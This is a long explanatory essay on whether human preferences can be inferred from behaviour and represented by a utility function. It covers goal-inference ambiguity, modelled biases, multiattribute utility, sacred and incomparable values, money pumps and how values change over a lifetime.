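| Explanation | Value of television | Value of phoning | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 1 | 0 | Always takes the higher value |
| She is always mistaken | −1 | 0 | Always takes the lower value |
| She has no goal | 0 | 0 | Watches television out of habit |

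A friend who thought she was rational would let her watch her programme. One who thought she was always mistaken would dial her brother's number for her, and one who thought she had no goal would see no reason to do either. Watching her longer would not help them agree. If she phones on her brother's birthday, we can reverse the values for birthdays in the first two explanations and add a birthday call to her habits in the third.

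A reader of Armstrong's blog post about the theorem objected that everyday behaviour rules out the absurd explanations. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so, he argued, he was clearly not always mistaken. Armstrong replied that it is easy to rule out a few explanations, but a great many remain. The objection also assumes that the reader did not want to stab himself, when his behaviour was supposed to show what he wanted.

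When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Most people would probably guess that the woman wants to phone her brother but keeps putting it off. A program containing this explanation can also work out what she does every Sunday. With a few extra lines, it could turn her actions into any of the three explanations in the table, so none of them needs a much longer program than the sensible one.

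A few extra lines could also reverse both the woman's goal and the way her planner responds to it. The two changes cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same. Simplicity therefore cannot reliably distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much a social security number affects what someone will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements that vary from person to person. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 which choices in the Allais paradox were rational, they got different answers, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

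This part of the case is open to doubt. The sensible explanation may be long, but human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that produces it might still describe goals and biases. Similar reasoning would also cause trouble in physics, where we could replace any set of laws with a single law listing everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there. But a physicist who only wants to predict events can use either version, while someone who wants to help the woman has to know which part of the explanation is her goal. The argument about reversing her goal also does not depend on which explanation is longest.

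People still infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone.

Knowing how someone reached a decision can help us infer what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand will almost certainly win, but Bob has been betting confidently. She stays in the game. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have been convinced by his confidence that he will win. Her action is the same either way, but we could tell which explanation was right if we knew whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner. We would still have to recognise which thoughts were which.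 Armstrong pointed out in a talk that if the labels were erased from a diagram of an agent's mind, the part for knowledge and the part for preferences could be interchangeable.

### Modelling particular mistakes

Some researchers make their assumptions explicit by listing the mistakes people might make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a strong bias towards whatever is available immediately. In its model, the value of something *d* steps away is its full value divided by 1 + *kd*, where *k* is the strength of the bias. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, $100 now is better than $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 today. Yet $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44) is better than $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). A person with this bias can therefore plan to wait for the $110 but prefer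 the $100 when day 30 arrives, although she has learned nothing new, a pattern called time inconsistency.

In their main example, a woman sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Suppose *k* is 1, and the donut shop is three steps away and the café five when she starts. At that point, she divides the value of the donut by 4 and that of the café by 6. She chooses the café, so she must value it more than 1.5 times as much as the donut. At the door of the donut shop, the donut has its full value and the café has a third of its value. She goes in, so she must value the café less than three times as much as the donut. Her behaviour therefore shows that she prefers the café, although she ends up eating a donut. Someone who foresaw the temptation might take a longer route to avoid it.

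Evans and colleagues' program calculates how likely the observed behaviour would be under many combinations of preferences, beliefs, bias and random error. They gave it three walks by the same person, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café. It calculated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and attributed her café visit to random error. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought she preferred the café, but with a margin of error of seven percentage points, opinion may have been evenly split.

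The explanations that the program rated most plausible for single walks also matched the human judges' choices. For example, a long detour to the café might mean that the walker was avoiding donuts, or that she was heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. This match suggests that the program's assumptions are similar to ours, but it cannot show that those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard than human judgement.

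In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. An observer sees which films she watches but not how much she enjoys them. If we assume only that her choices improve until her average loss from choosing badly approaches zero, the observer can learn what she likes best simply by guessing each time that it is whatever she chose last. But no method is guaranteed to reveal how much she likes everything else. If she settles on thrillers, for example, the observer may not be able to tell whether she likes comedies almost as much or hates them.

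The observer can learn more by assuming that her mistakes follow a precise pattern, in which the probability of choosing a film is proportional to e^(β*v*), where *v* is how much she currently thinks she likes that kind of film and β is how carefully she chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, as her estimates become accurate, the observer can work out the relative value of every option from how often she chooses it. If she ends up watching thrillers twice as often as comedies, she values thrillers 0.69 ÷ β more than comedies.

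That is 0.69 if β is 1, but 0.35 if β is 2. A careful person with mild preferences could watch the same films as a careless person with strong ones, so the observer must already know β to tell how strong the preferences are.

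## Can all of a person's values be put on one scale?

Anyone who advises a government on where to build an airport has to weigh cost against noise, safety and travel time. The usual method comes from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which explains how to build a utility function for several attributes from a person's answers to simple questions. The method works only if the person can answer those questions, and some philosophers think nobody can answer them when certain values are involved.

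### Adding and multiplying attributes

It is easy to compare two computers that differ only in brand. As Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, point out, it is much harder when the processor, disk, screen, memory and price all differ. Keeney and Raiffa therefore measure a person's utility for each attribute separately and then combine the results. The simplest way is to add them:

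*u*(pay, time) = *k*₁ × *u*₁(pay) + *k*₂ × *u*₂(time)

Here *u*₁ rises from 0 at the lowest pay under consideration to 1 at the highest, and *u*₂ does the same for free hours. The weights *k*₁ and *k*₂ add up to 1.

The woman whose utility was the square root of her pay plus the square root of her free hours has a function of this kind, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Suppose her pay could be £400 or £900 a week and her free hours 16 or 64, and she compares two gambles:

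| An even chance of | Utilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| £900 with 64 hours, or £400 with 16 hours | 11 or 6 | 8.5 |
| £900 with 16 hours, or £400 with 64 hours | 7 or 10 | 8.5 |

Suppose two gambles each give a person an even chance of high pay and an even chance of plenty of free time, and differ only in which pay goes with which hours. If her utility function is additive, the pairing doesn't affect her expected utility, so she is indifferent between them. Conversely, anyone who is indifferent between every such pair of gambles has an additive utility function.

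Many people would fail this test. One person might prefer the first gamble because money is little use to her without time to spend it. Another might prefer the second because she dreads a job with neither money nor time. Keeney and Raiffa's second formula covers both of them:

*u*(pay, time) = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + *k* × *k*₁*u*₁ × *k*₂*u*₂

The two weights no longer have to add up to 1, and the last term makes up the difference. When *k* is 0, that term disappears and the formula is additive again. Otherwise the formula is called multiplicative, because we can rewrite it as a product: 1 + *ku* = (1 + *kk*₁*u*₁) × (1 + *kk*₂*u*₂).

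To find the weights for the first person, we set her worst job (£400 and 16 free hours) at 0 and her best (£900 and 64 free hours) at 1. Suppose she thinks high pay with few free hours is as good as a 30% chance of the best job and a 70% chance of the worst, so *k*₁ is 0.3. She thinks low pay with many free hours is as good as a 40% chance of the best job and a 60% chance of the worst, so *k*₂ is 0.4. These weights add up to 0.7, so the last term must add 0.3 for the best job to score 1, which makes *k* 2.5. The higher pay adds 0.3 to her utility if she has few free hours but 0.6 if she has many, so pay and time are complements for her. She values the first gamble at 0.5 and the second at only 0.35.

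If the second person's weights are 0.7 and 0.8, her last term is −0.5. The higher pay adds 0.7 to her utility when she has few hours and only 0.2 when she has many, so each attribute partly substitutes for the other. She values the first gamble at 0.5 and the second at 0.75.

The multiplicative formula also has conditions. A person's attitude to gambles on pay must not depend on how much free time she has, and her attitude to gambles on free time must not depend on her pay. For the woman with the square roots, an even chance of £400 or £900 is worth the same as a certain £625, whether she has 16 free hours or 64. With three or more attributes, the rate at which she trades one for another must also not depend on the rest. This can easily fail, since she may give up far more pay for a free hour when her father is ill than when he is well.

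Advisers have still found the formulas useful. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) describes measuring the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She had to balance the risk of running short against wasting blood that passed its 21-day legal limit. He checked that the conditions held and obtained a function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well. In another case he describes, Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe it was to land with various combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They compared each pilot's function with the landings he chose from forty pairs, and were satisfied with the match.

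The nurse and the pilots could compare one attribute with another because they knew what they were trying to achieve. Someone weighing a career against a friendship may have no such purpose.

### Absolute priority

A person can refuse a trade-off by giving one value absolute priority. A car buyer who puts safety first in this way always takes the safer car, and considers fuel economy only when two cars are exactly equally safe. Such preferences are called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then, among words that share it, by the second.

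The buyer can compare any two cars, and her preferences never run in a circle. Yet in 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that no utility function fits them if both attributes vary continuously. Suppose one did. At each level of safety, she prefers a car with good fuel economy to one with poor fuel economy, so there is a gap between their utilities. The gaps for different levels of safety cannot overlap, because she prefers every car at the safer level to every car at the less safe one. Each gap therefore contains a fraction, such as 3/7, that no other gap contains. All the fractions can be put in a list (first, second, third and so on), but no such list can cover every point on a continuous scale. There are therefore more levels of safety than fractions, so the gaps cannot all fit on the number line. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*,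 extends the argument to a buyer who first judges the mix of safety and mileage and uses mileage alone to break ties.

This result depends on safety varying continuously. If safety came in five grades, we could give each car its grade plus a fraction below 1 for its fuel economy, and she would always prefer the car with the higher number. Even when safety is continuous, she needs only two utility functions, one for safety and one for fuel economy, as long as she consults safety first. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, credits this solution to John Chipman, who showed in 1960 that an ordered list of utility functions can represent any complete and transitive preferences.

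Absolute priority for one value is much harder to maintain when choices involve risk. A woman who gives her survival absolute priority over money will not cross the street for $10 million, because crossing slightly raises her chance of being killed. Her preferences violate the continuity axiom, however few outcomes there are. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives a version of expected utility theory for people like her, in which each gamble has a list of expected utilities instead of a single one. She would compare the chances of survival first, and money would matter only if those were exactly equal. Since they almost never are, survival would decide almost all her choices.

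Most people who say "safety first" probably mean something milder, such as insisting on a certain level of safety and then looking for the best price. A single utility function can represent that rule by giving a large bonus to every car that reaches the required level.

### Sacred values

People sometimes talk as if they held absolute priorities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred when a community treats it as too important to trade for ordinary goods such as money. In a 2000 study by Tetlock and four colleagues, some participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. Other participants read about a tragic trade-off, in which the administrator could save only one of two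 sick boys.

Participants condemned the administrator who kept the money for the hospital. They also judged an administrator who saved the boy after long deliberation more harshly than one who saved him at once. In the tragic case, long deliberation improved their opinion of the administrator. A person with lexicographic preferences would have no obvious reason to mind how long the administrator took if he reached the right answer. The participants seem to have thought that a decent person would not even consider the price.

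People may also disapprove of a trade-off and still make it. In another study from 2000, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner questioned people who had said that some value should never be traded. Many of them accepted a trade when the harm was small or unlikely enough compared with the benefit, which they would not have done if the value had absolute priority.

In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and two colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about possible peace deals and found a different pattern. Some participants regarded the land or the right of return as sacred. Adding money to a deal that gave up part of a sacred value made these people angrier and more willing to support violence. A symbolic concession by the other side, such as giving up one of its own sacred claims, reduced their anger and support for violence. If they had only given the land absolute priority, the money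 should have been irrelevant or slightly welcome. They probably saw the deal as a painful compromise without the money and as a sale with it.

An economist could represent this by treating "peace with a concession" and "peace with a concession, for money" as different outcomes, as with regret in the Allais paradox. The experiments therefore do not prove that sacred values cannot be represented by a utility function, but they suggest that a function based only on land and money would leave out what the participants cared about most.

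### Options that nobody can rank

A person with an absolute priority can always say which option she prefers, but in other cases that question seems to have no answer. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that there are many ultimate values, such as liberty and equality, which conflict with one another, and that no common measure can settle every conflict. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, stresses that this is a claim about the values themselves, not about human ignorance, and concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

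Berlin's pluralism threatens the completeness axiom only if some conflicts between values leave a person unable to rank her options. Pay and free time also lack a natural common unit, but the woman with the square roots can still rank every job. A utility function requires only that she rank the options, not that her values all be of the same kind.

Joseph Raz offered a test for whether two options are incomparable in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A graduate could become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and she does not think either career would be better for her. If the two were equally good, any improvement to one should make it the better choice. But if the lawyer's salary rises by £1,000 a year, she prefers this to the original legal career and still doesn't think it better than the clarinet. The two careers were therefore not equally good, and since neither was better, they were incomparable.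 No assignment of numbers can reproduce her judgements, because for any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal.

Ruth Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but denies that this makes them incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the more creative artist. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. We can imagine Talentlessi improving a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks it implausible that one small improvement in the same kind of talent could make him incomparable with Mozart if he was comparable before. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although none of the three usual relations (more, less or equally creative) holds between them. She calls the fourth relation "parity".

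The argument resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet if we take enough grains, no heap is left. A critic may likewise doubt that comparability survives every step from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, even if each step looks harmless. The dispute makes little difference for a utility function, which assigns a number to each option. One number must be greater than, less than or equal to another, so numbers can represent neither parity nor a complete failure of comparison.

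### Ignorance and vagueness

Some philosophers reply that the graduate just doesn't know which career is better. She might also be unable to tell which of two large jars holds more coins, even after one coin is added to the first. Yet either one jar holds more than the other or they hold the same number. The careers could likewise have an ordinary ranking that she doesn't know.

The reply that she is ignorant works only if she doesn't know her own utilities. If she doesn't know how either career will turn out, each career is a lottery, and expected utility theory already allows for that. When two lotteries have equal expected utility, another £1,000 in every outcome of one should still decide between them. Chang doubts that such ignorance explains every case. Someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant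 cup of the coffee would not taste better than the tea either. It is hard to see what further fact about her own taste she could be missing.

Another reply is that "better" is vague. In 1997 John Broome compared one fixed alternative with a series of options like the clarinet careers, which run from miserable to glorious. A legal career is clearly better than the first few and clearly worse than the last few, but its comparison with those in between has no clear answer. "Bald" is vague in the same way, since no exact number of hairs marks the point at which a man stops being bald. We could draw the line at many equally reasonable places, and the same may be true of the point at which the clarinet becomes better than the law.

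Raz's test cannot distinguish this from incomparability, because a small pay rise improves the legal career only slightly and may leave it inside the zone. The two views differ on whether there is a hidden or undrawn line between better and worse. They make similar predictions about the graduate's hesitation, and the same mathematics can describe it.

### Several utility functions at once

Instead of one utility function, the graduate can have a set of them, each a reasonable way to weigh her values. She prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree. Suppose she has two, one that gives more weight to security and one that gives more weight to music:

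| Career | Security function | Music function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 6 |
| Law with £1,000 more | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Clarinet | 7 | 9 |

The two functions reproduce Raz's pattern. Both are higher for law with the extra £1,000 than without it, so she prefers law with the extra money. One is higher for the clarinet than for either version of law and the other is lower, so she ranks the clarinet neither above nor below either version.

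The set can still rule out some options. If every £1,000 adds 0.1 to both functions, a rise of more than £30,000 in the lawyer's salary would make law better on both, and a cut of more than £30,000 would make the clarinet better on both. We could test this by offering her different salaries. By contrast, an ordered list of functions, like the car buyer's, always produces a complete ranking, as Mandler notes, because the first function that distinguishes two options determines which ranks higher.

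Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. In 1962 he showed that without it, a person who satisfies the other axioms still has a utility function that agrees with every preference she holds. The average of the graduate's two functions is an example. It is 8 for law, 8.1 for law with the extra money and 8 for the clarinet, so it correctly ranks the better-paid legal job above the other legal job. But it also ranks the better-paid job above the clarinet, although she does not prefer it. A single function therefore adds preferences she lacks, and an observer who saw only the function could not tell which ones it had added.

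In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that using a set of utility functions avoids this problem. If a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy independence, transitivity and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that she likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every function in the set. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the special case in which one function is enough.

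If the utility functions in a set rank the careers differently, the set does not determine which one the graduate should choose. Spizzirri points out that an AI system in this position would have to weight the values implicitly, choose arbitrarily or leave the decision to a human. The graduate could toss a coin without thinking that the careers are equally good, but others could then learn less about her preferences from her choice than it would seem. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) want AI systems to allow for incomplete preferences. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, they point out that a person forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently the next time, and so look irrational.

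### Can a trader exploit incomplete preferences?

The man with the apple, the pear and the orange lost money because his preferences were circular. According to a related argument, gaps in a person's preferences can also lose them money. Suppose the graduate holds an offer from a law firm that includes the extra £1,000. An agent offers to exchange it for a place in an orchestra. She doesn't think the orchestra is worse, so she may accept. The agent then offers to exchange the orchestra place for the original legal job, without the extra money. She doesn't think that is worse than the orchestra either, so she may accept again. If she accepts both, she ends up with the same legal job but £1,000 less.

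The agent can next offer her an orchestra place with slightly lower pay, and then a legal job with lower pay still. Each exchange is between two careers she cannot rank, yet she becomes steadily worse off by her own standards.

This money pump is weaker than the one with the fruit, because the man wanted every trade and the graduate is only willing to make hers. She could avoid the loss by keeping what she has unless the new offer is better, a rule that the economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 for people with incomplete preferences. But if she starts with the original legal job and could exchange it for the orchestra, and then the orchestra for the better-paid legal job, the rule will make her refuse the first exchange and miss the extra £1,000, unless she looks ahead.

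A more flexible rule is never to accept an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She can exchange the better-paid legal job for the orchestra. But when the agent then offers her the original legal job, she refuses, because she remembers giving up the same job with £1,000 more. She keeps the orchestra place, which she doesn't consider worse than any other option she had. The rule also lets her make both exchanges in the profitable sequence, since the better-paid job is not worse than either of the options she gives up. She can follow the rule without deciding whether law is better than music.

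The rule makes her choices depend on the past. Suppose a second graduate has the same preferences but began with the orchestra place and was never offered £1,000 more. She may exchange the orchestra place for the original legal job, but the first graduate may not, although both now face the same two options. Johan Gustafsson, who defends the completeness axiom in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), holds that a rational choice should depend only on what is still possible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that a rational agent need not comply with expected utility theory.

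Gustafsson's principle is attractive when it stops people spending more money to recover what they have already lost. It is less obviously right here, because the first graduate uses her memory of an offer she turned down to avoid ending up with something she would never have chosen over it, not to recover a loss. Her rule requires a good memory, though, and over a whole career she might lose track of what she has given up.

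## How do preferences change, and can one utility function include the change?

A graduate who chooses law at 22 may wish at 40 that she had chosen music. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes one ranking at one time, so it doesn't show whether a single utility function can describe her at both ages. One function could do so if her deeper tastes stayed the same and only her circumstances changed. Otherwise she has one function at 22 and another at 40, and needs some way to decide which to follow.

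### How much values change

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. The participants rated how important nine values, including security, pleasure, achievement and caring for others, were to them seven times. The researchers compared the order of each person's values in 2008 with the order in 2020. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order had not changed, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.61, and half the participants scored above 0.70.

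They also checked whether people who cared more than others about a value still did so later. Averaged over the nine values, the correlation between people's first answers and their later ones was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after 12. Values can hardly change so much in one year and so little in the next eleven, so much of the apparent change probably comes from imprecise answers. If nobody's values really changed in the first year, and answers were equally imprecise throughout, the correlation between people's true values in 2008 and 2020 would be about 0.44 ÷ 0.53 = 0.83. Any real change in the first year would make it lower.

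The order of a person's values was least stable among Millennials (average correlation 0.48) and most stable among Baby Boomers (0.64). As Millennials grew older, they came to care more about security and independence and less about power and excitement. Leijen and colleagues found no such shifts in the oldest generation. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two long-running German surveys and found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life.

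People's most important values also seem to last longest. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern among 2,875 Australian adults surveyed twice, two years apart. A utility function that describes someone well today may therefore become inaccurate first about the things they care about least.

Attitudes to risk are harder to track. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of risk preference. For some measures, people said how willing they were to take risks. For others, they reported how often they did risky things such as smoking, or they chose between gambles or played similar games. The paper estimated that about 61% of the difference between people in stated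 willingness was real and not random error, compared with 60% for reported habits and only 25% for gambles and games.

Stated willingness, reported habits and behaviour in the tasks were also barely correlated, at around 0.1 or less. A person's choices between gambles may therefore differ from last year's even if the person has not changed. This is a difficulty for von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which uses such choices to measure utility.

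### Whether people expect to change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argued that people of all ages know they have changed a lot but expect to change little in the future. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the main studies, they randomly assigned participants either to recall what they had been like ten years earlier or to predict what they would be like ten years later. They then compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds predicted over the next decade with those that 40-year-olds recalled over the previous one.

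People recalled more past change than they predicted for the future in their personality, in values such as success and security, and in preferences such as a favourite food, hobby or kind of music. The gap in values and preferences shrank with age but remained among people over 50.

In a smaller study, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert. The average was $129 among those who imagined seeing their current favourite band in ten years' time, and $80 among those who imagined seeing, in the coming week, the band that was their favourite ten years ago. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for future chances to enjoy what they like now. Some of the difference may arise because a band can get worse in ten years, even if its listeners' tastes stay the same.

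The sample was not typical. The main participants had answered an online survey after watching a French television show, and only 20% of them were men, as Medical Xpress (2013) noted. More seriously, the researchers relied on memory instead of following people for ten years. They tried to check those memories against a survey that had tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the Americans scored 0.52. The participants scored 0.51 for the past they recalled and 0.65 for the future they predicted. This suggests that their memories were about right and their predictions wrong, but the two groups lived in different countries and took different tests.

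The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a subtler problem, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (Psychological Statistics, 2013) illustrates with an example. A man scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion. He expects his score to change by 15 points in the next ten years but doesn't know in which direction. His best prediction of his future score is 50, halfway between 35 and 65, so he seems to expect no change.

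The questions about favourites have a similar flaw. Suppose each of a woman's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing. Her best guess for each one is that it will stay the same, so she predicts no changes, even though two will change on average. One of Quoidbach and colleagues' studies avoids this problem by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person and how much they expected to change, and it found the same gap between reported and expected change. But readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the other data where they could and reported that most of the illusion disappeared.

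A later study, *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019), did follow people over time. It used data on 2,390 Americans who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating ten years later. Most did not show the illusion. When they were surveyed again after nine years, 38% had predicted the amount of change correctly and 26% had changed less than they predicted. The other 36% had changed more.

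The original researchers reached the opposite conclusion from the same survey. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, pointed out that average satisfaction can stay level while individuals' satisfaction rises and falls. In reply, Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, confirmed that people's ratings had moved by 0.97 points on average, compared with the 0.82 people had predicted. But when Busseri and Harris took direction into account, they found that people in their thirties, forties and fifties had expected too much improvement, and those in their seventies too much decline. Both sides can be right, since a minority who change much more than they expect can raise the average change. Life satisfaction is also a poor test of changing preferences, because someone's life can get better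 or worse while she goes on wanting the same things.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) measured values and personality directly in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*. They surveyed 155 students twice over a year and 203 others over the four months around their graduation. Most measures showed more change than the students had predicted, and a disproportionate share of the error came from students who changed for the worse. On one personality test, students whose scores fell by 12 points on average had expected a rise of nearly 4. Those whose scores rose by 13 had expected a rise of nearly 8.

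Random error may explain part of this. People give their current rating and their prediction in the same sitting, but a later rating contains new errors, which look like unexpected change. Molouki and colleagues found the general pattern on every measure except a ten-question personality test, which gave much more consistent results after two weeks than their five-question test. Young people probably underestimate how much they may change for the worse, but it is less certain that people underestimate change in general.

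### What counts as a change of preference

Suppose a woman who went to concerts every month at 25 hardly ever goes at 35. Her preference for live music may have changed, but there are other possible explanations:

| What changed | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs | She has heard that the sound is now terrible | Take her to one good concert |
| Her mood | She has been tired and low this month | Ask again in a few weeks |
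| Her circumstances | She has a child and no babysitter | Offer her a free babysitter |
| Her values | She no longer cares about live music | See whether she still stays at home after all of these |

People's moods can affect their plans for much later. In 2007 Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang found that people who ordered winter clothing on colder days were more likely to return it, apparently because they had treated a passing wish for a warm coat as a lasting one.

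A useful survey would offer people the same choices at the same prices each time, and ask separately what they believed about each option. It would repeat the questions after a few weeks and again after several years, so that researchers could estimate how much of the apparent change was mood or error. It would also record income, health and family life. Leijen and colleagues mention studies of people before and after emigrating, becoming parents or living through an earthquake. These events give researchers a date for the change, but becoming a parent changes a person's circumstances at the same time as it may change her values, so the two are hard to separate.

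Even a perfect survey could not easily separate the effects of ageing from those of history. A person's age is the current year minus their year of birth, so 12 years of history pass whenever someone ages 12 years. If 30-year-olds care more about security when they reach 42, the cause may be their age or a financial crisis. Comparing them with people who were already 42 at the start introduces a difference in generation. Replication Index's *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes this criticism of research on personality traits. Separating the effects of age, history and generation requires an assumption from outside the data, for example that generation makes no difference.

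What we can learn about the woman who gave up concerts is limited in a similar way. If she still stays at home after we have ruled out every other explanation we can think of, we conclude that her values have changed, but we may have missed a circumstance. Some economists have gone much further and tried to explain all such changes by circumstances.

### Fixed tastes and rational addiction

In their 1977 article *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed treating tastes as unchanging over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. They argued that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices, incomes or skills.

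Music is one of their main examples. In their account, a listener wants musical enjoyment rather than hours of music for their own sake, and enjoyment takes both time and a trained ear. Each hour of listening trains her ear a little, so she gets more enjoyment from the next. She may listen to one hour a week at first and five hours later, although she values a given amount of enjoyment exactly as much as before. She now needs less time to produce that amount.

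Stigler and Becker wanted to stop economists from explaining every puzzle by saying that tastes had changed. Their own method can be just as empty if we can invent a hidden skill after seeing the behaviour. We could always say that the woman who stopped going to concerts had lost some skill in enjoying them. To test the approach, we need a rule for how the hidden skill grows and how it affects behaviour.

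Becker and Kevin Murphy gave such a rule for addiction in 1988. In their theory, a smoker's utility each year depends on how much she smokes (*c*), on her other purchases (*y*), and on a stock of past smoking (*S*). A simple version of her lifetime utility is

*U* = *u*(*c*₁, *y*₁, *S*₁) + *d* × *u*(*c*₂, *y*₂, *S*₂) + *d*² × *u*(*c*₃, *y*₃, *S*₃) + …

where *d* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later years count for less. The stock changes according to

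*S*₂ = (1 − *f*) × *S*₁ + *c*₁

and so on each year, where *f* is the fraction of the stock that fades in a year. The function *u* never changes. A heavy smoker and a beginner want different things because *S* is different, so one utility function includes the whole course of the addiction.

Becker and Murphy assume that the stock has two effects. It makes the smoker worse off at any level of smoking, for instance by damaging her health. It also makes another cigarette more valuable to her, which is why she smokes more as the habit grows.

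For example, suppose a woman starts with no stock, plans for only two years and counts both equally. Past smoking fades completely after a year, so her stock in the second year is the number of cigarettes a day she smoked in the first. Let her yearly utility from smoking be

10*c* − ½*c*² + ½*cS* − 6*S*

minus the price of a cigarette times *c*. The price is in units of utility, so a price of 4 means that the same money could have bought her 4 units from other things.

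In the first year, one more cigarette a day costs her 4 in money and 6 in later harm, which cancels the 10 at the start of the formula. The remaining effects are the falling enjoyment of each extra cigarette, which takes off *c*₁, and the greater enjoyment of smoking next year, which adds half of *c*₂. She therefore does best to smoke half as much in the first year as in the second. If the government announces that the price will rise from 4 to 7 in the second year, she will smoke less then, so she has less reason to build up the habit now:

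| Cigarettes a day | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead, price stays at 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Looks ahead, price will rise to 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Ignores the future, price stays at 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Ignores the future, price will rise to 7 | 6 | 6 |

Becker and Murphy's theory, in which smokers consider the future, predicts that announcing a price rise will reduce smoking before the price goes up. A smoker who ignores the future doesn't react until the price rises.

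In 1994 Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman tested the theory with yearly cigarette sales in American states and found that smoking depended on future as well as past consumption. But in 2004 Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the same kind of test to other goods and found that milk appeared to be addictive too.

Gruber and Koszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, designed a more direct test. They used monthly smoking data to check whether smokers responded to state tax increases that legislators had passed but that had not yet taken effect, and found that they did. However, *Price Isn't Everything*, which examines smoking by pregnant women around tax changes, warns that other influences may change at the same time as taxes. For example, if a state raised its tax just as smoking was becoming less acceptable there, smoking would fall before the tax took effect even if nobody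 was looking ahead.

Other tests also give the theory partial support. In *An Assessment of the Forward-Looking Hypothesis of the Demand for Cigarettes*, Kaestner and Callison derived further predictions from smokers' concern for their future health and found "generally supportive" results. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* tests Becker and Murphy's theory separately by age and education. Younger and less educated smokers seemed to look ahead much less than others.

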